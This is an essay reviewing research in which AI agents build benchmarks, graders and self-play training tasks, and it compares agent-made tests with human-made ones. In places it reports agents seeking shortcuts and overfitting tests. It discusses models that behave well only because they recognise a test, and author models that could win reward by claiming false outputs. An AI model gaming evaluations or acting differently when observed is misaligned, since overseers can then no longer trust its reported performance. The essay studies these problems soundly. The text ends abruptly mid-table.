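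Difficulty is 1 if the target model's pass rate over six fresh attempts lies between 0.125 and 0.75, which means one to four successes. Otherwise it is 0. For a list of N behaviours,

coverage = min(1, behaviours covered / ⌈0.6N⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so three behaviours out of five earn full marks. Claude Opus 5 acts as the judge and counts a behaviour as covered only if it can quote a step where the target model faced the decision in question. Luo and colleagues don't demand the whole list, because in an early run every task that covered all of it was also a copy of the original.

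Suppose a task has no defects, the target model solves it in three of six attempts, and it covers two of five behaviours. The task scores 1 × 1 × 2/3, or 0.67. If the target model had solved it five times, the task would have scored 0.

| Author | Tasks in the pass-rate band | Of those, passed the gate | Usable tasks out of 48 | Coverage of usable tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 9 | 0.967 | 0.184 |
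| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100% | 10 | 0.833 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100% | 7 | 0.952 | 0.139 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 9 | 0.700 | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 5 | 0.931 | 0.097 |

The best agent averaged 0.184 out of 1. Scores were low mostly because at least three-quarters of every agent's tasks were too easy or too hard. The usable tasks mostly led the target model to the right decisions. But each coverage figure comes from only five to ten tasks, and a task can get full marks even if two-fifths of the list is missing.

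The order of the agents in the table means little. Chance could easily produce a spread of 5 to 10 usable tasks out of 48. The order also changed completely between fields. Qwen3.8-Max came first on command-line tasks but scored zero on office tasks.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only agent that wrote tasks for itself. It placed the most tasks in the band, twelve, but seven of them failed the gate. Luo and colleagues explain that the easiest way to match the original's pass rate is to stay close to the original, which the gate does not allow.

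They also read the records of the agents' work and found several habits that all five shared. The agents spent most of the session studying the target model's attempts and left little time to try out their own drafts. They estimated the pass rate from a single attempt, made one large change and delivered the result without testing it again. Some added a difficult condition and then explained it in the instructions to be fair to the solver. For example, an agent writing expense tasks might hide a precedence clause in the March policy and then tell the assistant that the March policy takes precedence.

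Kimi K3 did much better with more time, improving in all three fields. With 180 minutes per task, it scored 0.541 and produced 29 usable tasks, up from 9. But Luo and colleagues also raised the agent's reasoning effort to the maximum for these runs, so the extra time may not account for the whole gain. The cost per usable task hardly changed, at $12.62 compared with $11.88, not counting the target model's attempts or the judge.

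### What six attempts can show about difficulty

The target model's observed success rate on a task can fall inside the band even when its true rate is well outside it. The table gives the chance of one to four successes in six independent attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of landing in the band |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 11% |

A task that the target model solves nine times in ten will pass as suitably difficult about 11% of the time. An author that wrote only tasks with a true success rate of 5% would place 26% of them in the band, more than any of the five agents managed in 45 minutes. The agents probably wrote tasks of mixed difficulty, but the trial can't show how many of their usable tasks were at the right level. Of the tasks that the target model solves half the time, 12% would also wrongly fall outside the band.

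More attempts would make the measurement more reliable. With 24 attempts and the same limits, a task with a 90% success rate would fall within the band only 3% of the time, and one with a 5% success rate 12% of the time. But using 24 attempts would also quadruple the number of official attempts, and some of the original tasks allow a solver several hours.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, which is that they did no training, so nobody knows whether a task that exposes a weakness also helps to repair it. One of their examples shows why this is doubtful. The original task asked for a Slack message about a customer's email, and the target model solved it every time. Kimi K3 replaced it with a task that supplied ten alert emails and asked for a list of the critical incidents still open, which the target model got right in two of six attempts. The new task was meant to make the model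 decide which of two conflicting sources governs, but its instructions tell the solver to compare timestamps and use the latest update. An agent that always goes by the date, like the expense assistant, would get this part right for the wrong reason, and training on the task could reinforce that habit.

The scoring rule allows this because it measures whether the target model reached the decision, not whether it decided badly. Someone who commissions tasks to fix a specific fault would also want to know that the fault caused the failures.

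### A complete benchmark, with and without direction

A whole benchmark leaves more for the author to decide, including what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October 2026 paper from Meta that also introduces HackBench, a test of how well models find cheating in records of agents' work, describes a trial of this kind called AutoBenchmark. The author was Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, and its job was to build ten tasks that test AI research agents. It revised them over ten rounds, as follows:

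1. *Proposal.* The author decides which ability to measure, considers several ways of measuring it, collects sources and writes the tasks, grading criteria and reference solutions.
2. *Admission.* A program runs the reference solutions against the real verifier. If they score below 0.9, the author has to repair the benchmark before any solver tries it.
3. *Solving.* Muse Spark 1.1 and a much weaker model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, attempt each task once.
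4. *Review.* Muse Spark 1.1 also judges whether the benchmark measures what it should, is correct, can be solved and would be useful, and gives an overall verdict. A version has to pass all five judgments.
5. *Selection.* The next round starts from the accepted version on which Muse Spark 1.1 scored lowest.

An author that works against the same solvers for ten rounds may find tasks that confuse those solvers but are easy for other solvers. The researchers therefore used two held-out solvers whose results the author never saw. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B attempted every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempted only the final one.

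In one run, the agent writing the tests had no human direction. In others, people gave it either one sentence about what to measure or a detailed specification with selected source documents. *Rebuttal Bench* tests whether a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's objection, and *Graveyard Bench* tests whether an agent can avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed. The table gives Claude Opus 5's scores out of 100.

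| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the author | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 84.4 |

Working on its own, the agent wrote a benchmark that a strong model could almost completely solve. The drop from 98.0 to 65.9 overstates what detailed direction adds, because the two benchmarks also cover different subjects. When the subject stayed the same, replacing a one-sentence instruction with detailed direction lowered the score by 17 points on Rebuttal Bench and 6 on Graveyard Bench. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the specification and the documents, because people supplied both together.

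A further experiment shows that an author may need help carrying out an idea it already has. After five rounds on *SilentTrain Bench*, where agents look for bugs that quietly make a model's training worse, Muse Spark 1.1 still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two branches. In one, people told the author to set a job lasting several hours, to use complete files from real software projects instead of shortened imitations, and to test how the repaired program behaved. These instructions didn't change what the benchmark was supposed to measure. In the other, the author continued alone. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the final version from the guided branch and 83.8 on the final version from the unguided one.

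### Defects that scores cannot reveal

The reviews in step 4 found faults that nobody could have spotted from the solvers' scores. In one version of Rebuttal Bench, a note in a file of supposedly neutral evidence said that a table lacked the models the reviewer had asked for, which gave away that the authors hadn't fully answered the objection. The solvers got nearly everything right, which would also have happened if the topic had been too easy. A test-writing agent that saw only the scores might have looked for a harder topic and leaked the answers again.

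Two tasks in another version used programming mistakes so well known that the solvers had probably memorised the solutions. In a third case, the author cited a chapter of a book on causal inference but had saved only the university's home page. A source can be missing whether the score is high or low.

The review also changed which versions the author built on. In the run with detailed direction, the fifth version of Rebuttal Bench had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but it failed the check on whether solvers could do the tasks. The author went back to the third version and, three rounds after the rejected one, reached 43.5 with a version that passed all five judgments. In the run without direction, the first three versions all scored 100, but the first failed all five judgments and the third failed only two, so the author was improving the benchmark even though the score didn't change.

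These examples show that a reviewing model can find real faults, but not how many it misses. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and decided whether the benchmark was sound, so it could have made the same mistake in every role. Low scores from the held-out solvers wouldn't reveal such a mistake.

The trial was also small. If the scores for individual tasks had a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over ten tasks would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, and the 6-point difference on Graveyard Bench could easily be due to chance. The result on Rebuttal Bench is more convincing, because Nemotron's score fell from 81 to 39.1 and nobody had used Nemotron's results to select the final version. The benchmark made without direction comes from a single run, so another run might have produced one on a better subject.

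### Writing the grader

Some trials supply the agent's work and require only a way to grade it. In the May 2026 paper *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, researchers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced AgentEvalBench, a set of 20 agents for jobs such as planning trips, answering questions about PDFs and managing network switches. A coding assistant had to write two evaluation programs for each agent, one from a general request and one from specific requirements, for a total of 40 cases.

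The main measure, *Eval@1*, is the share of cases where the program runs and produces a meaningful result on the first attempt. A program fails if it gives every agent the same score, uses invented data instead of the agent's real records, or treats the agent's own predictions as the correct answers. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model.

| How the model wrote the evaluation | Eval@1 |
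|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 17.5% |
| Coding assistant with the agent's source code only | 60.0% |
| Coding assistant with source code and records of runs | 35.0% |
| The same, with a plan first | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent: a plan, plus instructions and code templates for evaluation | 65.0% |

The paper's headline improvement "from 17.5% to 65%" is the difference between the single prompt and EvalAgent, the researchers' own system. EvalAgent succeeded in 26 of the 40 cases, and the best ordinary coding assistant succeeded in 24. The researchers say some of the assistant's 24 successful programs ran on stand-in data instead of real behaviour, although their definition of Eval@1 should have excluded such programs.

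Eval@1 depends heavily on whether the code runs. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures had the same cause, a missing function that one library expects by default, and the researchers estimate that fixing this alone would raise its Eval@1 rate to 87.5%. The rate fell to 20% when EvalAgent couldn't look up current documentation for the software libraries it used.

An evaluation program can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. The model used keyword counting for 20% of the 20 agents when it had EvalAgent's instructions, and for 35% to 75% without them, depending on the method. One program graded travel plans by looking for 30 action words, so "the museum was closed" earned as much credit as a detailed visit plan. In another case, the evaluation plan called for an expert to rate the answers from 1 to 5, but the code searched for keywords instead.

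Three experts compared EvalAgent's work with that of the assistant that planned first. They preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of 200 judgments about qualities such as relevance and clear code. Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the remaining comparisons, chose the same overall winner as the experts in 39 of 40 cases. It agreed with them on 75% of the individual judgments, less than the roughly 80% it would have matched by always choosing EvalAgent. These results don't establish whether the programs give good agents higher scores than bad ones.

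*VerifierBench* tests how well agents write verifiers for 222 tasks from existing benchmarks. The researchers run the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases whose correct verdicts they know, including unusual but valid solutions and attempts to cheat. They score the results with a normalised form of balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting valid solutions and rejecting invalid ones. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1.

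All of them were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. In the records the researchers analysed, most of the wrongly rejected solutions were rejected by verifiers that accepted no solution to the task at all. In the expense example, a verifier might require a field in the approval form that the company's software doesn't have. It would correctly fail the assistant that paid the €52, but also fail every assistant that asked the manager.

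The agents often missed such faults because their own test solutions relied on the same mistaken assumption, or because they never checked that any correct solution passed. AutoBenchmark's rule about reference solutions would prevent only the second mistake.

Overly strict verifiers can also distort the other trials, because they make tasks look harder than they are. Suppose the target model in AutoDataBench solves a task six times, but the verifier accepts only the three solutions that use a particular file format, which puts the task in the middle of the band. None of the eight defects covers a verifier that accepts some correct answers and rejects others, so the task could count as good training material. A model trained on it would learn to prefer that format.

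### Reproducing the verdict of an expensive test

A benchmark for agents can take days to run and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a small test that ranks models in the same order would be valuable. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 16 hours to build one. Each agent received the scores and records of seven models on an existing benchmark and had to write about 50 new tasks and a verifier. The existing benchmark was either SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 repairs to real software, or Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

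The researchers then collected fresh answers from those seven models and from three others the agent had never seen. They counted how many pairs of models the new test put in the same order as the original benchmark. A random order would match the benchmark on about half the pairs.

| Agent that built the test | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 60% |
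| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 43% |

The ten results average 53%. The data are too weak to support Zhu and colleagues' view that the relatively good results of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 suggest that models better at coding are also better at building tests. If ten tests each ranked the ten models at random, the best test would get about 69% of the pairs right on average, which is what Claude Opus 4.7 achieved on Terminal-Bench.

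Some agents fitted their tests to the models they could see. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version of SWE-bench ordered 70% of the visible pairs correctly, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a new model. GLM-5.2 combined three kinds of grading and tried seven sets of weights, and the share of visible pairs in the right order rose from 65% to 75%. When the same seven models gave fresh answers, its final test ordered 55% of the pairs correctly. The agent had apparently tuned the grading to chance features of one set of answers, much as the simulated analyst did with the reused holdout data.

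Many of the tests also failed to separate the models. On six of the ten, the scores were less than half as spread out as on the original benchmark, and all three new models got the same score on one of the tests Claude Opus 4.7 wrote.

Part of the disagreement may come from the original rankings. When two models have nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified, a second run could reverse their order. It would help to know how often repeated runs rank the models the same way, since no cheap substitute can be expected to match the original rankings more often than a rerun does.

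### Starting from a vague goal

All these trials at least specified what kind of test the agent should write. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left that open too. Its agents received only a general goal, such as "improve at research". An agent had to interpret the goal, choose data, decide how to improve a model or the scaffold around it, and devise checks for whether the changes had worked. The researchers scored the results on 520 hidden questions that experts had written for six such goals.

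The agents easily completed rounds of training and revision, but changes to a model's weights rarely produced gains, and those gains were unstable. The best scaffold an agent developed was still worse than Qwen-Agent, an existing scaffold that engineers had built. Wu and colleagues found that agents often trained on unsuitable data and trusted checks that were too narrow, so improvements on their own checks did not carry over to the hidden questions. Further training sometimes undid earlier progress.

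The goal for the expense assistant might be to "get better at handling claims". An agent could write twenty taxi claims, train the assistant until it handled all of them correctly, and stop. The assistant might then handle hotel bills worse than before, and the agent would miss this because it tested only taxi claims.

Better checks alone would probably not have been enough for the agents in *Aspire*. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 AI research tasks from Scale AI for which people have already written the checks. Each task comes with a working baseline and a validation script that the agent can run as often as it likes, and a hidden test decides the score. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 100 means the best theoretically possible result. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, averaged 29.7. Building better evaluators is one of the ten research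 areas, but the overall averages combine it with areas such as training data and model design, so they don't show how well agents do at it. Yi and Gosai attribute the low scores partly to agents that stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. The agents in *Aspire* may have had these problems too.

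## Agent-made tests compared with tests made by people

The agents in *Aspire* did better on their own checks but not on questions written by experts. Developers who want to replace a human-made test with an agent-made one need both tests to support the same conclusions, such as which of two assistants to use. The usual way to check this is to give the same models both tests and compare the scores.

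### BenchMaker

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, compared model-written questions with three human-made benchmarks: MATH, MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). They judge a benchmark by ten criteria in four groups:

- *Validity:* whether the answer key is correct, and whether the questions test the requested ability.
- *Diversity:* how much the questions vary in wording, in meaning and in which models get them right.
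- *Difficulty:* whether the difficulty labels are accurate, and how hard the hardest questions are.
- *The benchmark as a whole:* whether models' scores match those on a human-made benchmark, whether rewording the request changes the results, and what the benchmark costs in time and money.

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o mini for a benchmark, the questions suited the subject and cost very little to produce. However, a judge rated the correctness of the mathematics answers at 0.69, on a scale where the human-made benchmark scores 1. The questions were also repetitive in wording and content, and the hardest ones were too easy. The difficulty labels were almost unrelated to how often models failed.

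The researchers' own system, BenchMaker, addresses each of these faults separately. To reduce wrong answers, the model checks each part of a question while writing it, then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses one. BenchMaker measures a question's difficulty by the share of the model's attempts that disagree with the key, instead of asking the model to guess. To make the questions harder, it shows the model the hardest ones so far and asks for a harder one. For variety, it assigns each question random attributes, such as a topic, and keeps the most distinctive of five drafts.

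In mathematics, the checks on answers raised the correctness score from 0.66 to 0.99. Models' error rate on the hardest questions then fell from 55% to 43%, probably because some correct answers had been marked wrong when the answer key was incorrect. The steps that made questions harder raised the error rate to 65%, the same as on MATH, but lowered the correctness score to 0.92.

Across 21 models, accuracy on BenchMaker's questions, which cost half a cent each, had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on MATH, 0.97 with MMLU-Pro and 0.95 with HellaSwag. This agreement is close, but almost any reasonable test will put models in roughly the right order if the group includes both very weak and very strong ones. Plain prompting, despite its faults, already reached correlations of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro and 0.84 with HellaSwag.

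Other experiments found weaker agreement. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from largely the same group, reports an average correlation of 0.655 for benchmarks written by seven models, before any correction. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. These tests preserved a reference ranking much better in some subjects than in others. A figure of 0.97 for academic questions may therefore not hold for expense claims.

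### Human review of BenchHarness

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, put more weight on human review. Their system, BenchHarness (earlier called Benchmark Agent), turns existing labelled data into new tests. Given a request, such as a test of whether a model can follow one speaker while others talk over them, agents divide it into subtasks, find suitable datasets, write the items and review them. The researchers used it to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, with text, images and sound.

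Two people independently reviewed the same 50 items from each benchmark, and an item failed if either of them rejected it. By this rule, 99.1% of the items made real use of the picture or recording, and 99.6% required the requested ability. Reviewers also checked all 3,200 answers and found 98.2% correct.

To check consistency, the researchers compared the reviewers' verdicts with scores from two judge models. When one reviewer rejected an item, the other usually did too, and both models usually gave it the lowest score. But the reviewers' pass rates imply only ten rejections in total, so this agreement is based on very few cases.

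The checks weren't independent either, because GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the items, helped the reviewers verify the answers and served as one of the two judges. It also came first or tied for first on six of the seven image tests. That may be because it was the strongest model in the comparison, but the results don't rule out that the tests suited it.

On six of the benchmarks, the researchers also tested models on the original tasks from the same data. Models scored 80–100% on the originals and 6 to 73 points lower on the new items. Like AutoSciBench's comparison with human-made tasks, this shows the new items are harder. It doesn't show that they measure what a person would have measured, because they test different abilities from the originals.

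### Occupational exams

del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, had models write exams for real jobs. They started from a US government database of occupations, which lists 2,058 core tasks for jobs in business, management and computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out the tasks that a remote exam could test with text alone and no tools. Only 149, or 7%, qualified.

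For each exam, a single model wrote:

1. an overview for the examiner;
2. instructions for the candidate;
3. invented materials, such as a table of accounts;
4. the required answer format;
5. an answer key;
6. a Python script that graded the answers.

The same model then checked that the exam made sense and didn't depend on missing images or invented websites. The answer key also had to score at least 99% on the grading script. By these checks, 83% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exams were usable, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 16% of o3's. The researchers had developed the procedure with Claude, which probably gave Claude an advantage. In one of o3's rejected exams, candidates had to repair a program and then themselves report whether it passed its tests, so they could have passed the exam just by writing "pass".

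Thirteen models took the exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest median score, 79 out of 100, with o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 78. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5, and those released in 2025 averaged 66.5.

Much of this improvement probably came from fewer invalid submissions rather than greater skill at the jobs. On average, about 34% of submissions from the 2024 models were invalid, compared with 5% from the 2025 models. Nearly half of GPT-4o's were invalid, often because it explained how to take the exam instead of taking it. Invalid submissions apparently scored zero. They are failures, but they don't show whether a model can do the work, such as calculating a tax bill. Leaving them out would raise the average scores to roughly 62 for the 2024 models and 70 for the 2025 models, which would shrink the gap from 26 points to about 8.

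### Why agreement in ranking is weaker than validity

All three authors' exams ranked the candidates in much the same order. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler take this as evidence of real differences in ability. But all the exams required answers in the same strict format, so a model that handled the format badly would do badly on all of them. The agreement shows that the exams measure something in common, but that may be skill with the format rather than skill at the job.

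Human-made and agent-made tests can agree because they share a flaw. Suppose finance staff and an agent each write a test with conflicting policy documents, and both happen to use only cases where the older document governs. An assistant that always picks the older document scores 100% on both tests, while one that reads the documents carefully but makes occasional mistakes scores 80% on both. The two tests produce the same ranking, with the worse assistant first.

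Faulty tasks can also make every score wrong without changing the ranking. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that other models had written from recorded runs with online tools. In 104 of the tasks, the recorded run did not consistently meet the task's own requirements. Leaving those tasks out raised every model's score by about six points but did not change the ranking. Someone choosing between the models could therefore ignore the faulty tasks, but they matter when deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to make payments.

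When an agent-made test disagrees with a human-made one, the human-made test may be the flawed one. In *Silencer*, some models did relatively badly on every model-written benchmark. The researchers traced this to questions from the human-made benchmarks, which had leaked into those models' training data and inflated their scores on the human-made benchmarks.

### Authors and judges that favour their own family

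In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts, translate all three models' texts and judge the translations. When a model both wrote the texts and judged the results, it ranked itself first. The researchers measured this bias by comparing a model's average rank on its own test with its rank on the other two models' tests. The table shows by how many places each model favoured itself in translation into English from four languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara.

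| Model | Wrote the texts only | Wrote the texts and judged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Half a place is a large bias when only three models are ranked. But when the models wrote in English, the bias was at most 0.15 places in either direction. Most agent tests are in English or another major language, so the half-place figure probably overstates their bias.

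In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues investigated why models score higher on benchmarks they wrote themselves. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, then compared this ratio on the model's own benchmark and on a human-made one. The ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60%, a gain of 0.103 is worth about 6 points. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it takes the test. Choice of topic and writing style accounted for the rest. When several models corrected one another's keys, reworded one another's questions and combined their tests, the average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

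Studies that average over many models usually find less bias. In DynamicMCPBench, models did only 0.5 points better on tasks written by their own family. That average hides a large exception: GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. Removing each model's family tasks moved it from second place to third but left the overall ranking almost unchanged. Zheng and colleagues also found mostly modest effects, and *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports differences of −0.5 points for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini and +2.0 for Claude. The Brookings exams give a mixed picture. On the 13 tasks for which all three authors produced usable exams, the average scores were:

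| Author of the exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.2 |

Only o3 had a clear advantage on its own exams. Gemini came last on the exams it wrote.

Using a related model as the judge doesn't remove the bias. In *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured stories by other GPT models about as much as its own, relative to human ratings. Excluding judges from the same family left the order of the models unchanged. Rubrics don't reliably remove the bias either. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), most judges using rubrics still gave related models too much credit, though two Llama judges gave related models too little on medical questions.

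### Scenarios that a model recognises as tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 92%. Both people and models were better at spotting tests in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

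Many of the tests came from well-known public benchmarks, so agents are not alone in writing artificial scenarios. Agent-made tests may still contain their own clues that they are artificial. If every invented expense claim has a round amount, two short policies and exactly one contradiction, the assistant could learn to recognise the pattern. Developers could measure how well it does so by mixing agent-made claims, claims invented by staff and real claims, then asking the assistant to pick out the real ones.

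If an assistant recognises a test, the harm depends on what the test measures. Knowing that a claim is invented doesn't help the assistant work out which policy applies. But if the test measures whether the assistant gives in to an angry employee, as a Bloom test might, the assistant may behave well only because it knows it's being tested. Recognising the test doesn't prove that this happened, so developers also need to compare the assistant's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in similar cases from real work.

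### Narrow and repetitive topics

Xu and colleagues asked Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude for texts on a variety of topics and in a variety of lengths and styles, but all three models used a narrower vocabulary in Bemba and Aymara than human writers did. Gemini repeated at least ten four-word sequences in 22.3% of its texts and GPT-4.1 did so in 5.8%, while Claude did so in none.

Repetition also made the bias worse. When the researchers kept only the 50 least similar of each model's 200 texts, the models gained less from having written the texts than they did with the 50 most similar. The advantage fell from 0.24 places to 0.17 for Gemini, from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.21 to a slight disadvantage for Claude.

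More varied wording doesn't necessarily make a test more informative. BenchMaker greatly increased the variety of words in its mathematics questions by using random attributes and choosing between drafts, but which models answered correctly varied no more from question to question than before. Counting the policies and types of mistake that a test covers would therefore measure its variety better than counting distinct words.

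### Defects in human-made tests

Tests made by people contain errors, as agent-made tests do. Professional developers had screened all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of these tasks that its model o3 had often failed. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected correct repairs. This isn't the rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model had failed, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) were faulty.

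The table sets this figure beside those for model-written tests, and adds the retail tasks on which Keren and colleagues tried their verifier agent.

| Test | Author | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | Model | 6 of 80 questions (7.5%) had a wrong answer or were confusing |
| BenchHarness | Model, using existing labelled data | 1.8% of 3,200 answers were wrong |
| DynamicMCPBench | Models | 104 of 750 tasks (14%) did not match their own recorded run |
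| Retail customer service | People | 9 of 86 tasks (10%) were invalid |
| SWE-bench Verified | People | At least 82 of 500 tasks (16%) were faulty |

The table can't show whether agents or people make fewer mistakes, because the checks differed and short questions are easier to get right than tasks for agents. Only 80 of BenchMaker's questions were checked, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. But nothing here suggests that the tests people make for agents are nearly free of faults.

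A model's mistakes in an answer key can distort a comparison more than a person's, even at the same error rate. Suppose 8 of 100 expense questions have wrong answer keys. If a person made the mistakes, most models will probably lose a similar number of points. If one of the competing models wrote the key, it might repeat five of its mistakes and get credit for them, while another model repeats only one. The model that wrote the key would then gain four points on its rival without being any better at the job. Developers can remove much of this advantage by having finance staff, or a model that isn't in the comparison, work out the answers independently.

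## Training experiments in which a model sets its own tasks

A wrong answer key distorts a comparison between models, but it can do more damage when a model trains on tasks it wrote itself, because the model can learn the mistake, write more tasks that depend on it and train on those too. Self-play experiments, mostly in programming or mathematics, show when training on self-written tasks improves or harms a model.

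### Absolute Zero: an interpreter supplies the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model as both author and solver. They gave it no human-made training set, only a single example program that returns its input unchanged. Each round works as follows:

1. The author looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a short Python program and an input.
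2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs in two runs.
3. The system hides the output, the input or the program, and the solver has to work out the missing part. If the program is missing, the solver gets a description and half of a set of example inputs and outputs.
4. The interpreter checks the answer. When the input is missing, any input that produces the right output counts.
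5. The solver earns 1 for a right answer and loses points for a wrong or badly formatted one. The author earns the difficulty reward described earlier, which is 1 − s for a success rate s strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise nothing.

Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult tasks earn the task-writing model the highest reward, but with eight attempts per task, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved four times earns only 0.5. Rewarding rarely solved tasks does less harm here because the interpreter ensures that even those tasks have a correct answer.

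The method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-made tasks scored 48.6. The Qwen model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although every training task was about a program. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-made mathematics problems.

Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on tasks with correct answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the final average was just 1.4 points lower. When they stopped showing the task writer its earlier tasks, the average was 3 points lower.

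### R-Zero: a majority vote supplies the answers

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead of an interpreter to decide which answers count as correct. It starts with two copies of one model and trains them separately, one as an author that writes mathematics questions and the other as a solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The author's reward is highest when half of the ten answers match that answer, and lower for questions that resemble others in the batch. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers matched.

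After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6 to 49.9, according to the main results table, though the abstract gives a smaller gain of 6.49 points. When an untrained model wrote the questions, the solver reached only 45.0. As the questions became harder, the majority answers used as keys were wrong more often. Measured by agreement with GPT-4o's answers, the share of correct keys fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In the fourth round, the model's average score dropped by 2.6 points. Smaller models declined earlier, and the smallest got worse after a single round.

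Wrong answer keys probably don't explain the whole decline. When Huang and colleagues checked the keys with Gemini, 71% were rated correct in the smallest model's best round, compared with 49% in the 4B model's. They suspect that training on self-made data also reduced the variety of the models' output or amplified their biases.

Using one model to both set and solve the tasks made results worse. The model's score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its answer keys were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but the interpreter keeps it from learning its own wrong answers.

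### Separating the gate from the reward

In Absolute Zero, the interpreter checks whether each task has a definite answer and whether the solver's answer is correct. R-Zero has nothing outside the model to make either check. *Survive or Collapse* describes experiments from May 2026 that remove these checks separately. In these experiments, one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes Python programs and predicts what they print.

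The gate admits a task only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any task in a readable format enters the training pool. The solver's reward for an answer a takes one of two forms:

- *Truth:* R = 1 if a matches the interpreter's output, and 0 otherwise.
- *Agreement:* R = k/16, where k is the number of answers in a group of 16 that match a, including a itself.

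The author's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. In some runs, success means matching the interpreter's output. In others, it means matching the author's claimed output, so the author could get the maximum reward by claiming a false output that the solver would never produce.

The table shows the final accuracy of all seven configurations, in Python and in a much simpler language.

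| Author's answer key | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Interpreter | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
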